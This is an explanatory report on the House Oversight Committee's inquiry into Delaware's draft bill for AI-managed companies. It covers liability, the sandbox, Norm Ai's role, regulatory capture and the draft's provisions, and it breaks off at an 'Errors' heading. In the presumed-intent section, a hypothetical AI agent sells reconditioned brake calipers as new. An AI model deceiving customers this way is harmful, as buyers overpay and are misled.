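# The House Oversight Committee's Inquiry into Delaware's Proposed AI-Run Companies

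## Delaware companies, limited liability and AI agents

Delaware officials have proposed a new type of business, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage. On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, to ask for documents about the plan. Comer wanted details of any safety assessments and of the industry's involvement, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). In announcing the inquiry, the committee cited a lack of transparency and said the plan would shield whoever is behind an AIC from liability for harm to consumers, the public and business partners. Comer also fears that little-known interests are using state AI initiatives to turn regulation against their competitors, according to Le Fil IA's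 *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026), an AI-written French summary of an Ars Technica report.

The House Oversight Committee, formally the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, is the main investigative committee of the House of Representatives. House rules let it investigate any matter at any time, even one under another committee's jurisdiction, according to the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Committee Jurisdiction* page.

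The plan is a 36-page draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated June 2 and written for the state legislature, the Delaware General Assembly. As of November 19, when Quinn described it in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026), it was still a draft and no legislator had introduced it. Its terms may change before anyone votes.

### Legal entities, corporations and LLCs

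A legal entity is an organization that the law treats as separate from the people who own and run it. It can own a building, borrow money, sign a contract, and sue or be sued in its own name, and it usually continues to exist after an owner dies or sells their stake. Because an entity cannot act physically, people act for it. For example, when a director signs a lease on a company's behalf, the company owes the rent, not the director.

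The draft bill defines "entity" to include corporations, partnerships, trusts, limited liability companies and government agencies, among others, but not individuals. Only a Delaware entity could apply to set up an AIC during the draft's trial period, so a person who wanted one would first have to form an ordinary Delaware company to own it. The AIC could test its business only with other entities.

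The AIC would also be a legal entity, but the AI agent would not. John Nay, chief executive of the company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, are two of the plan's promoters. They explain in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026) that the AIC would hold property, take on obligations and go to court in its own name, at the agent's direction. If the agent decided to buy a van, the AIC would own it and owe the price.

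A corporation divides its ownership into shares. The shareholders elect a board of directors, which oversees the business and appoints officers, such as a chief executive, to run it day to day. Most large publicly traded companies are corporations.

The limited liability company (LLC) is newer than the corporation and has a looser structure. Wyoming passed the first American LLC statute in 1977, and Delaware passed its own in 1992. An LLC's owners, called members, make a contract called an operating agreement that sets out who runs the business and how they share the profits. They can run it themselves or appoint a manager. An LLC needs no board and can have a single owner. LLCs make up almost three quarters of the business entities on Delaware's register, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*.

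The AIC takes most of its vocabulary from the LLC, including "member", "manager" and "operating agreement". It differs from the LLC in having exactly one member and an AI agent as its manager.

| | Corporation | LLC | Proposed AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | One or more shareholders | One or more members | A single member |
| Who runs it | A board of directors and the officers it appoints | The members, or a manager they choose | An AI agent that the member designates |
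| Main internal rules | Certificate of incorporation and bylaws | Operating agreement | Operating agreement |
| Number in Delaware at the end of 2025 | 425,765 | 1,653,329 | None |

### Limited liability and veil piercing

Limited liability is the rule that a company's owners do not owe its debts merely because they own it. Suppose a woman puts $20,000 into an LLC that delivers groceries. The LLC's driver, an employee, carelessly hits a cyclist, and a court orders the LLC to pay the cyclist $150,000. The LLC has no insurance, and its only assets are a van and some cash, worth $30,000 together. The cyclist can collect that $30,000 but bears the remaining $120,000 of the loss. The owner loses the money she put in but keeps her house and her savings. If she had run the business without forming a company, she would owe the full $150,000 herself.

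The rule protects an owner only from debts she would owe because she owns the company. If she had driven the van carelessly herself, she would be liable even with an LLC. Banks also often ask the owner of a small company to guarantee its loan personally, which makes her liable for that debt. Lawyers call people like the cyclist involuntary creditors because, unlike a bank, they have no chance to bargain for such protection beforehand.

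The AIC's drafters want the same basic protection for its member. In an interview with the local news outlet Spotlight Delaware (2026), John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer and the draft bill's principal author, compared it to any LLC, which he said people form so that the owners are "not automatically liable for the debts and obligations of the entity". The qualifier "automatically" is needed because the draft also lists circumstances in which the member would have to pay, such as a failure to keep the AIC adequately funded.

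Courts can also set limited liability aside. If the owner of the grocery business had used the LLC as a front, for instance by moving its money into her own account to keep it from creditors, a judge might order her to pay its debts herself. Lawyers call this piercing the corporate veil, and judges do it sparingly.

### Why one state's company law matters nationally

Almost all American companies are formed under state law, and their founders can choose a state where they neither live nor do business. A firm with all its staff and customers in Texas can be a Delaware company if it files a short certificate, pays the fees and keeps a registered agent in Delaware, a person or firm that accepts legal papers on its behalf.

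The choice matters well outside Delaware because of the internal affairs doctrine. Courts in every state generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to dealings among the company, its owners and its managers. They generally use the same law to decide whether the owners must pay the company's debts. Most other matters are governed by the law of the state where they happen. If the grocery business were a Delaware LLC with its van in Ohio, Ohio law would cover the driver's wages and the rules of the road, but an Ohio judge would normally apply Delaware law to decide whether the cyclist could collect from the owner's savings.

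Under the draft bill, Delaware law would govern an AIC's internal affairs and its member's liability for its debts. It would also govern the AIC's contracts, unless a contract provides otherwise, and the AIC's liability for injuries, unless another state's law applies under the ordinary rules for choosing between states' laws. No AIC exists, so no court has decided whether other states would treat one as they treat an LLC.

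Delaware has about a million residents and had 2,287,728 registered business entities at the end of 2025, according to a count by the Delaware Division of Corporations. They include over two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Delaware also accounts for nearly 70% of US initial public offerings, in which a company first sells its shares to the public. The number of entities rose by about 130,000 in 2025 despite worries that companies would leave for other states, Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported.

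The division's report attributes this position to flexible company statutes, an experienced local bar, a filing office that can process most documents within 30 minutes and the Court of Chancery. That court hears company disputes without a jury, and appeals from it go directly to the Delaware Supreme Court. The division says the court has produced most of the modern case law on US corporations. The division has an interest in saying so, since it sells the registrations, and company taxes and fees supply about a third of the state's revenue. But a large body of past decisions often lets a company's lawyers predict how a judge will rule before a dispute begins.

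Founders across the country could therefore use a new type of Delaware company. During the trial period, however, the draft provides for "limited access to the market in this State", although the officials in charge could make agreements with other regulators that let an AIC's owner operate elsewhere.

### AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks, while a chatbot answers questions and leaves a person to decide what to do with the answers. Sunita Chandrasekaran, a computer scientist at the University of Delaware, described the difference to Spotlight Delaware by calling the agent the "doer". If a shopkeeper asks a chatbot about low stock, it gives advice or perhaps writes an order for the shopkeeper to email. An agent with access to the shop's systems can check stock against the sales records, compare suppliers, place the order and pay for it.

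Many AI agents use a large language model, the same kind of software as a chatbot. A developer connects the model to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system, and gives it a goal. The model produces an instruction for one of the tools, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result to the model. This cycle repeats until the task is finished or the program reaches a limit that the developer set. A person may approve every step, only the expensive ones, or none.

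The draft bill defines an AI agent as a software system that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions and takes actions toward "specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision or intervention. The word "routine" allows occasional human intervention, but a program that waits for a human to approve every action would probably fall outside the definition, however capable it was.

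Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar, makes a similar distinction between agents and tools that produce content. In *Agents, Inc*, he notes that agents can enter into contracts, carry out financial transactions and communicate with third parties. A chatbot's error is a wrong answer, which a careful reader may catch. But an agent may email the wrong person, disclose data or delete a whole database, Kevin Bhimani, a software engineer on Chandrasekaran's team, told Spotlight Delaware.

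An AI agent named Luna already runs Andon Market, a small store in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. Luna hires the staff and decides on stock, prices and daily operations, Quinn reported.

In law, "agent" has long meant someone with authority to act on another's behalf, such as an estate agent selling a house for its owner. Calling an AI system an agent does not give it that legal status. The draft bill sets out the AI agent's legal role under a separate term, "manager", which means the AI agent that the member has designated to run the AIC.

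### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a temporary program that exempts firms from specified rules while they test something new under official supervision. The term comes from computing, where a sandbox is a closed-off environment for running untested software so that a fault cannot damage the rest of the system. Britain's financial regulator opened an early and widely copied sandbox for new financial products in 2016.

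Delaware's version began with a joint resolution that became law in July 2025. It directed the state's Artificial Intelligence Commission to work with the Secretary of State on a sandbox for AI agents, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50 (2025). Under the draft bill that followed, the program would last 30 months, and each participant would have up to 24 months to complete its test. Applicants would list the Delaware statutes, regulations or licensing requirements they wanted waived, and a state committee would decide which ones to waive. Delaware's criminal and consumer protection laws would apply throughout, as would federal law, which a state cannot waive.

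Sandboxes usually give existing kinds of firms some relief from the rules. Delaware's would also create a new kind of firm, the AIC, which could exist only inside the program. A company that joined would receive both a set of waivers and a legal form with limited liability for its owner, and it might want the legal form without much need for the waivers. Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting of the commission that she wants to move the AIC out of the sandbox and into Delaware's permanent law if the tests go well.

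## The committee's letter and Delaware's response

In his October 26 letter, Comer gave Meyer until November 9 to supply the documents on the AIC, including those on safety assessments and industry involvement. He also warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives, TechSpot reported. Such a law could affect states that have no plans for an AI-run company. The letter was a request, not a subpoena, so it did not by itself compel Meyer to comply.

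Comer had already opened at least two inquiries involving AI in 2026. In March he wrote to Booking Holdings, Expedia, Uber, Lyft and Instacart about "surveillance pricing", the use of algorithms and personal data to work out how much each customer would pay, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Comer Investigates Use of Artificial Intelligence to Set Prices for Consumers* (2026). In May he asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for documents on possible conflicts between Altman's personal investments and his work at the company, as Wieder reported in *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts*. Unlike those inquiries into companies' own conduct, the Delaware letter was addressed to a state government and concerned a bill that no legislator had introduced.

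### Comer's objections

Comer objects that putting an AI in charge of a company could protect its owners and investors from liability when the company causes harm.

In the headline of its announcement, republished by Targeted News Service, the committee also objects to a "Lack of Transparency". Comer's request about industry involvement concerns how the plan was developed. The draft bill could limit what the public learns once AICs are operating. Quinn reported that it would exempt from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act many records that companies submit to state regulators.

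The request about industry involvement also relates to the third objection, Comer's fear that little-known interests are using regulation against their rivals. A company that helps write a rule may be able to shape it to suit its own products.

### Delaware's response

By October 28, Meyer's office had told Ars Technica that it was reviewing the letter. It is unclear whether Delaware sent the committee any documents by the deadline or has sent any since.

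Meyer had shown support for the idea months earlier. In April the billionaire Mark Cuban wrote on X that a US state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to hold a steady value. Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to Delaware's sandbox initiative, Spotlight Delaware reported. The draft bill is narrower than Cuban's suggestion because only an existing Delaware entity could apply to set up an AIC.

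Patibanda-Sanchez made a longer case for the plan in her July *Fortune* essay with Nay. They start from a 2023 *Science* article in which Nay and others argued that several states' laws do not clearly bar a company run entirely by an AI agent. If that is right, rejecting the AIC might not keep AI agents from running companies.

Supporters of the plan also argue that giving autonomous systems a legal identity would make their actions traceable and give injured people someone to sue. This does not fully answer Comer's objection about liability, because a company can be easy to sue and still protect its owner, as the LLC did in the grocery example.

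Patibanda-Sanchez has also said that Delaware would benefit financially from the fees people would pay to form AICs. Corporate taxes and fees already bring the state more than $2 billion a year.

Comer has little time left to pursue the inquiry as chair. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and will take control and gain subpoena power on January 3, 2027, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. A Democratic chair will then decide whether to continue investigating Meyer, a fellow Democrat. Delaware legislators are likely to introduce the bill in 2027, so Comer will probably no longer be chair when they consider it.

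## Who drafted the proposal, and the objection about competition

Comer's fear about competition depends on who shaped the plan and what they could gain from it. Norm Ai, the legal AI company that Nay runs, describes itself as the state's partner. It is unclear when the company became involved or whether it influenced the text.

### From a resolution to a draft bill

The work began with the Delaware AI Commission, which the legislature created in 2024. The Commission recommends laws and policies to legislators and the state's chief information officer, according to the Delaware Code's *Delaware Artificial Intelligence (AI) Commission* subchapter, but it cannot make law itself. Industry was represented on it from the start. In 2024 the members elected Richard Jester, an AI program manager at the bank JPMorgan Chase, as secretary, Spotlight Delaware reported.

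Krista Griffith, the Democratic state representative who chairs the Commission, was the lead sponsor of House Joint Resolution 7 (HJR 7), which led to the sandbox plan. The House passed it on June 26, 2025 and the Senate on June 30, according to Plural Policy's *HJR 7* (2025). The resolution singled out corporate governance, or how companies make decisions and oversee the people who run them, and gave the Commission until January 2, 2026 to report.

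According to BillTrack50, three Democrats and two Republicans sponsored the resolution, so the idea of a sandbox had Republican support in Delaware well before a Republican in Congress objected to the AIC. But the sponsors backed a sandbox in general terms, and the text of the AIC came almost a year later.

Meyer signed the resolution on July 23. The state's announcement, Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025), mentioned interest from "top tech firms on the West Coast" without naming any. It also encouraged companies to contact the Secretary of State's office and the Commission, though the state did not yet have a bill to show them.

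Two days later the Commission approved the project, Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox* reported. Patibanda-Sanchez told the members that an AI agent could perhaps raise money or buy companies, but probably could not form an LLC because Delaware's procedures have "human touches" built in. She asked whether the state should change that, and said officials had far more questions than answers. Patrick Callahan, a commissioner and former tech entrepreneur, said regulators and the public would be involved "from the start".

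The Commission then set up a sandbox subcommittee chaired by Callahan, and Patibanda-Sanchez formed a separate group to study how a sandbox might work. By December she had briefed the subcommittee on her group's progress. Its members planned to turn the ideas into draft legislation in the following weeks, according to the Delaware AI Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). It is unclear who belonged to the Secretary of State's group. If a company influenced the basic design, it could have done so through that group, and Comer's request about industry involvement would probably cover the group's papers.

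The draft bill followed in June 2026, about five months later than the governor's office had promised. Its principal author, Zeberkiewicz, practices at Richards, Layton & Finger, a law firm in Wilmington. Outside lawyers often write Delaware's company law. Amendments to the state's corporation statute, for example, usually start in a committee of the state bar association. These lawyers know the subject better than most legislators, but they earn their living advising the companies that use the law. A new type of company would bring work to many firms in Wilmington, including Zeberkiewicz's.

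The sponsor line on the draft is blank. Cyndie Romer, a Democratic representative who co-sponsored HJR 7 and sits on the subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware that the legislature would not consider the proposal until 2027. A newly elected General Assembly will be in office by then, and the earlier resolution does not require it to pass a bill.

### Norm Ai's role

In June, Spotlight Delaware reported that it was unclear whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the plan. Its article did not mention Norm Ai. The company's role drew attention on July 14, when *Fortune* published the essay by Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez.

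In that essay, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) write that a public-private partnership led by Norm Ai is developing "the framework for industry engagement with AICs". Norm Ai republished the essay on its own site and introduced it as the announcement of its "partnership with the state of Delaware".

In a public-private partnership, a government and a company share the work on a public project. The company may work for a fee, for free or in return for some other benefit, and it is unclear which applies here. It is also unclear what the framework will contain. It could be a set of technical standards for AI agents that manage companies, in which case Norm Ai could write standards that its own software already meets. If it is only a plan for finding applicants, Norm Ai would gain less from leading it.

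Some press accounts gave Norm Ai a larger part. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* attributed the whole initiative to the partnership. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* described Nay as the founder "whose firm helped design it". Both articles drew on the *Fortune* essay, which does not say that Norm Ai designed the AIC or wrote any of the bill. The essay is probably more reliable, since one author runs the company and the other runs the state office it works with. The draft bill does not name Norm Ai or any other supplier.

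The Next Web also warned readers that the proposal came from the official who would run the program and the founder of a company involved in it. The draft would make Patibanda-Sanchez chair of the Sandbox Committee, which would decide on applications. Norm Ai could apply, but only through a Delaware entity, or it could sell services to applicants. The *Fortune* page identifies both authors' jobs and the essay mentions the partnership, so the connection was not hidden, but readers could not learn there whether Norm Ai stood to make money.

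Norm Ai, which Nay founded in July 2023, sells AI agents that do legal and compliance work, meaning the checks a company makes to stay within the law. It also sells tools for governing other AI agents in regulated industries and advice on redesigning legal departments, and it has an affiliated law firm, Norm Law. Dina (2026) reported in *Norm Ai raises $120M at a $1.2B valuation* that the company had raised $120 million at a valuation of $1.2 billion, a week before the essay appeared. The venture capital firm Khosla Ventures led the round, which included Blackstone and Bain Capital Ventures, according to PYMNTS.

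The draft would create a need for some of these products. The AI agent managing an AIC would have to keep a signed record of every action, and the AIC would have to stay within its statement of purpose and hold a minimum amount of cash. If an agent closed 2,000 sales a day, no employee could check each one by hand, so the owner would probably buy software to do it. Norm Law could also help companies apply.

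The claim that Norm Ai would profit in this way is an inference from what it sells. There is no evidence that it asked for these terms, and a regulator would probably want good records and enough cash even if no software company were involved. Other companies could sell similar tools. The sandbox would be a small market for a company whose existing customers manage more than $30 trillion in assets. Norm Ai would have much more to gain if the AIC became permanent and other states copied it.

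### The case for a new kind of company

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business whatever legislators decide. They think a ban would fail because the people behind the technology will keep testing the limits of the law. They expect these businesses to move offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach if the United States gives them no legal way to operate. Delaware could instead admit AI-run companies to a supervised program, see how they behave and shut down any that cause trouble.

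Callahan made a similar point at a June meeting. He said that the investment bank Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms, and that the future the subcommittee was planning for had therefore arrived. This supports the claim that agents are already doing serious work, but it is weaker support for a new legal entity, because Morgan Stanley is an ordinary company that its customers can sue.

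The prediction about offshore businesses also has a weakness. Applicants to the sandbox would have to give their full legal names, disclose past convictions and open their records to audit. Someone who wanted to run an anonymous business beyond the reach of the courts would be unlikely to sign up. The program would more likely attract cautious companies that would otherwise wait or use an ordinary LLC. Delaware might still learn a good deal from these companies, though not much about the operators who worry the authors most.

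Legislators also have options besides a ban or a new type of company. They could require every company to have a human manager, for instance, or specify who is responsible when an existing type of company hands its decisions to software.

The authors also point out that people objected to earlier legal inventions, including the modern corporation and later the series LLC, which divides one company into compartments with separate assets and debts. The public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits itself to a social purpose, met resistance too. All three came into wide use. These examples show that early objections to a new type of company can fade, but they are all successes, and a fair test would include the forms that legislatures created and few people used. People also still made the decisions in all three types of company.

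The essay ends with the broader claim that democratically made law is the "ultimate source of AI alignment" (alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend). The authors reason that laws turn public values into written instructions that an AI agent can follow. Norm Ai's business rests on the same idea, which the company calls "agentic law" and defines as the embedding of law into AI agents. Nay may well believe the argument, which he made in *Science* the year he founded the company, but he also has a commercial reason to want legislators to accept it.

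### What Delaware could earn

Delaware has a financial interest of its own, which its officials have openly acknowledged. At the June meeting, Patibanda-Sanchez said a new type of entity would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues", Spotlight Delaware reported. The state is also trying to remain the leading place for American companies to incorporate after Elon Musk and others publicly attacked it.

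The sandbox would raise very little money. Under the draft written for the Delaware General Assembly, each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000, so 100 of them would bring in $100,000 a year. Companies already pay Delaware roughly $2 billion a year, and it would take about 20,000 AICs to add 1% to that. Delaware could reach that number only if AICs were allowed outside the sandbox and became a routine choice for new businesses, as Patibanda-Sanchez hopes. An owner from another state would also pay fees on the Delaware entity that held its AIC.

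Because the draft includes a tax, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each chamber to pass. Delaware's constitution requires that majority to impose a tax or license fee.

Delaware depends on company fees, which gives it a reason to please the owners who pay them, perhaps at the expense of people whom an AIC might harm. The effect on competition is less obvious, because the state earns more when more companies form, so its budget would benefit from low barriers and many applicants. If a deal reserved the AIC for Norm Ai or a few large companies, Delaware would lose the revenue it hopes for. The state also has a reason not to be too lax, because a scandal involving an AI-run company could damage the reputation that attracts all the others.

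### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. It seldom involves bribery. Officials dealing with a new technology often have to learn about it from the companies that sell it, and over time they may come to see the problems as those companies do. The result can be weak rules, which help the whole industry, or demanding rules that established firms can afford to follow and newcomers cannot. Comer's fear that companies will use regulation against their rivals is mainly about demanding rules.

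Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies prefer new regulatory systems because these are "far easier to control than old ones". She was writing about the industry's requests for special treatment, such as a federal agency that would regulate only AI. Her reasoning also fits a new state committee, which would start with no precedents and would hear mostly from the companies applying to it. The governor would fill two of its seats with people experienced in developing or implementing AI, who might work for companies with a stake in the committee's decisions. The draft has no conflict-of-interest rule for them, although Delaware's general ethics code for public officials might apply.

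Teachout's remedy is to spread enforcement among many bodies, so that a company that wins over one still has to deal with the others. The draft does some of this, since the committee could waive a rule only if the state agency that enforces it agreed, and the attorney general would have a vote on the committee.

#### Terms that could favor some companies

The minimum capital amount could do more than any other term to keep out small companies. An AIC would need at least that much in cash or securities it could quickly turn into cash, and its assets would have to exceed its debts by more than the same amount. The draft lets the Secretary of State set the amount, with no formula or upper limit. It also does not specify whether the amount would be the same for every AIC.

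If the Secretary of State chose $1 million, a large bank could easily set that aside, but two founders would have to raise it from investors and leave it unspent for as long as the AIC operated. At $10,000, the rule would hardly affect either of them. Applicants would also have to prove that they were adequately capitalized. The draft defines that term only for AICs, but if officials applied the definition to applicants as well, the founders might need the money twice. A high figure would have a legitimate purpose, since it would leave more money for anyone the AIC harmed. An official might therefore choose the same high figure to protect the public or to protect established companies.

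The draft's definition of "innovation" could also disadvantage companies that apply later. A company may test only an innovation, which the draft defines as the use of an AI agent to conduct business "in a novel manner" for someone's benefit. The draft leaves unclear whether a second AI-run freight broker would still be novel in June if the committee had admitted the first in January. A strict reading would give the first company in each line of business a period without AIC competitors.

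Waivers could also differ between rivals, since the committee could excuse each company only from rules that the company had listed. A company with experienced lawyers would probably list more rules than a startup in the same trade, and might get more exemptions. Competitors outside the sandbox would still have to follow all the rules. A rejected applicant could not appeal. The Sandbox Administrator or the committee could also add eligibility requirements without following Delaware's Administrative Procedures Act, which normally requires agencies to give notice of new rules and take public comments.

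Companies would benefit from starting early. To get the full 24 months for its test, a company would have to be registered in the first six months of the 30-month program. The committee would also set the application deadline. A company that had worked on the framework would know sooner than others what officials wanted to see. This is the most plausible advantage for Norm Ai, but it too is an inference. The company has not announced that it will apply.

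One restriction plainly favors established registered agents. Every AIC would need a registered agent in Delaware that already serves more than 50 entities that are not AICs, so a new firm could not enter the business by specializing in AICs. The rule probably has a sensible aim, to keep out agents who might disappear when an AIC is sued. It would still give established agents all the new business, but nothing in the draft suggests that Norm Ai would benefit from the rule.

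#### Terms that count against favoritism

Any Delaware entity that met the requirements could apply, wherever its founders lived, and the committee would have to publish the application form. The draft sets no limit on the number of participants and does not require anyone to use a particular company's software. It gives the committee 30 days to decide on an application, with limited extensions, so officials could not delay a rival's application indefinitely.

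The application fee would have to roughly match the cost of running the program. This would stop officials from setting an arbitrary fee to keep companies out, but the fee could still be high. If the program cost $500,000 a year and attracted 10 applications, the fee would have to be about $50,000. With 200 applications, it could fall to $2,500. A company would pay a separate fee for each innovation it wanted to test, which would matter most to a small firm with several ideas.

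The legal form itself would be a smaller privilege than it may seem, because competitors outside the sandbox could still get limited liability by setting up an ordinary LLC with a human manager.

The act would expire 36 months after becoming law unless the legislature extended it, which limits how long any unfair advantage could last. But some advantage might outlast the program, because early participants could have more influence over the permanent rules than companies that Delaware had turned away. Legislators would decide on a permanent law partly from the test results, and the companies that ran the tests would have the most experience to offer them.

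#### How much of the objection holds up

The public record shows that a company with a commercial interest is helping Delaware with the AIC, but not that the company shaped the bill to hurt its competitors. No term in the draft favors or excludes a particular firm. The risk to competition comes mostly from decisions that officials have yet to make, especially what capital figure to set and how to interpret "novel". Legislators could reduce that risk by writing a capital formula into the bill and making clear that a second company may test the same idea.

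Delaware and Norm Ai do not appear to have answered Comer's competition objection directly. Their best available reply is an invitation that predates his letter. In the July essay, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez invited other companies that build AI agents to "develop the AIC framework with us", and the state had made a similar offer to companies a year earlier. An open invitation is evidence against a plan to shut rivals out. But a competitor that accepted would join a partnership that Norm Ai leads, and might have to discuss its products with Norm Ai. The partnership agreement, if there is a written one, would show how much control Norm Ai has and what it receives in return.

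## How an AI agent would manage the company

Chapter 81 of the draft bill, titled the Artificial Intelligence Company Act, covers an AIC from formation to closure. In a hypothetical example, Harbor Holdings LLC, an ordinary Delaware company, wants an AI agent to run a wholesaler that buys truck parts from manufacturers and sells them to repair shops. The state has admitted Harbor Holdings to the sandbox, and the company plans to call the wholesaler Harbor Parts AIC.

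### Forming the company

Under § 81-201 of the draft written for the Delaware General Assembly, the future owner creates an AIC by filing a six-part certificate of formation with the Secretary of State. Section 81-111 requires the first member to sign the certificate, and the signer affirms under penalty of perjury that it is accurate, so an officer of Harbor Holdings would sign. The AI would therefore not set up the company itself, although the headline of Cawley's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* (2026) suggests that it would.

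| Required by § 81-201 | Harbor's entry |
|---|---|
| Name of the AIC | Harbor Parts AIC |
| Name of the member | Harbor Holdings LLC |
| Address of the registered office | An office in Wilmington |
| Name and address of the registered agent | A commercial firm at that office |
| Statement that an AI agent manages the AIC and conducts its business | The required statement |
| Statement of purpose | Buying new and reconditioned truck parts and selling them wholesale to repair businesses |

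The certificate may contain nothing else. A repair shop that looked it up would learn that an AI agent runs Harbor Parts, but not which agent. The shop could also tell from the company's name that an AI runs it, since § 81-106 requires the name to include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation.

An AIC can have only one member, so two investors who wanted to share Harbor Parts would each have to buy part of Harbor Holdings. Chapter 81 would allow an individual to be the member, as Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez suggest, but the sandbox would not.

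An ordinary Delaware corporation can state that it will pursue any lawful business. An AIC needs a "reasonably detailed" statement of purpose, and § 81-204 lets it act only within that statement. If the AI agent noticed that repair shops also wanted office furniture, it could not start selling furniture unless Harbor Holdings amended the certificate. Even then, selling furniture might fall outside the test that the state had approved.

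An AIC can have almost any lawful purpose, for profit or not. The only business § 81-203 rules out is banking. Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal author, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, and he said he did not think a company would do that in the real world. The bill would not prevent it, although the state could reject the application.

An AIC may not be the member of another AIC, so Harbor Parts could not directly own a second one to hold its riskiest contracts. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank explains the danger of such arrangements in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could split one business among many of them, with little money in each. The ban would only partly prevent this, because Chapter 81 does not limit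 how many AICs Harbor Holdings could own, and Harbor Parts could perhaps own an ordinary LLC that owned an AIC. The state could refuse such plans during the sandbox, so the gap would matter more if the chapter became permanent law.

Harbor Parts would also need a registered agent with a staffed office in Delaware. Under § 81-108, the registered agent would receive instructions for notifying the AI agent and contact details for a "member representative", a human whom Harbor Holdings chooses. The registered agent would have to forward any lawsuit to both the AIC and the representative, so a person would receive it even if the AI agent did not read it.

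The $1,000 annual tax would first be due on June 1 of the year after formation. If Harbor Parts did not pay, it could not sue in a Delaware court until it did, and the attorney general could ask the Court of Chancery to stop it from doing business. After three years without payment, the Secretary of State would have to cancel its certificate. That could happen only if legislators extended the act, which would otherwise expire first.

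### Running the business

Once the certificate takes effect, § 81-301 makes the AI agent the company's manager. The agent could choose suppliers, set prices, sign contracts and decide which repair shops could buy on credit. The same section makes it an agent of the AIC in the legal sense, so a contract it signed within its authority would bind Harbor Parts, as one signed by a human manager would.

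The operating agreement cannot change § 81-301, so Harbor Holdings could not manage the company itself and use the AI agent as an adviser. But Harbor Holdings would choose the agent and could retrain it, amend the statement of purpose or close the company. It could probably also set limits in the operating agreement, such as a $50,000 ceiling on any single order, because the manager must follow that agreement.

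Under § 81-205, the operating agreement must summarize the AI agent's structure, abilities and training. Harbor Holdings could change any of these without amending the agreement, as long as the summary stayed accurate. This gives owners a reason to keep the summary vague. "A large language model with access to purchasing and payment tools" would stay accurate through years of updates, while a summary that named the model and its version might be outdated within weeks.

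The draft requires the manager to document "any action" it takes in a signed record, but does not define "action". To buy one batch of brake pads, the agent might check the stock, compare 12 quotes, email three suppliers and make a payment. One record of the purchase might be enough, or each step might need its own. Harbor Holdings would also have to keep signed records of what it did as the member.

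Either the AI agent or the member could decide to pay a distribution, which is a transfer of money or other property from the AIC to its owner. After a profitable quarter, the agent could send Harbor Holdings $50,000 without being asked, unless the payment would leave Harbor Parts with less capital than the draft requires.

The draft assigns fiduciary duties, the legal duties of loyalty and care, to the member. The AI agent's stated duty is to comply with the operating agreement and the chapter. If Harbor Holdings diverted Harbor Parts' best orders to a rival wholesaler it owned, it would probably breach its duty of loyalty to Harbor Parts. But § 81-702 lets only the member sue on the AIC's behalf, so Harbor Holdings would have to sue itself. In practice, the duty might matter only in bankruptcy or after a court had appointed a receiver, an outsider who takes control of a company's affairs.

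#### Replacing the AI agent

If the supplier withdrew the AI agent, Harbor Parts would have no manager. Harbor Holdings would then have 30 days to designate another AI agent and would have to run the business in the meantime. Harbor Holdings' staff would need access to the orders, passwords and payment accounts from the first day, which might be difficult if only the old agent had used them. After 30 days without an agent, a creditor or the state could ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve Harbor Parts.

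The draft does not specify whether a brief outage leaves an AIC without a manager, or when an upgrade to the agent becomes a replacement. Harbor Holdings may change the agent's "structure", which might include swapping the underlying model for another company's. A court could treat the result as the same agent or as a new one that the member had to designate.

### Presumed knowledge and intent

Many legal rules depend on what someone knew or meant. To prove fraud, a buyer generally has to show that the seller made a false statement, knew it was false or did not care whether it was true, and intended the buyer to rely on it. Courts usually infer the seller's knowledge and intent from what its employees wrote, saw and said. Harbor Parts might have no employees, and its lawyers could argue that software has no beliefs or intentions.

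To prevent that defense, § 81-103 presumes that the AI agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive from" its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intends every act it takes or directs another person to take, along with any consequence that an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably foresee.

If Harbor Parts sold a repair shop 300 brake calipers as new when the supplier's invoice described them as reconditioned, the shop could point to the invoice in the agent's files. The law would presume that the AIC knew the calipers were not new. It would also presume that the agent meant to describe them as new and intended the obvious result, that the shop would overpay. The shop could establish all this without having to explain how a language model works.

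The words "can derive" cover much more than the invoice. A human buyer who once read about a recall might have forgotten it, and the law does not usually treat people as knowing everything they could work out. An AI agent trained on a large part of the internet could perhaps derive thousands of facts about the parts it sells, and Harbor Parts would be presumed to know all of them.

#### Errors

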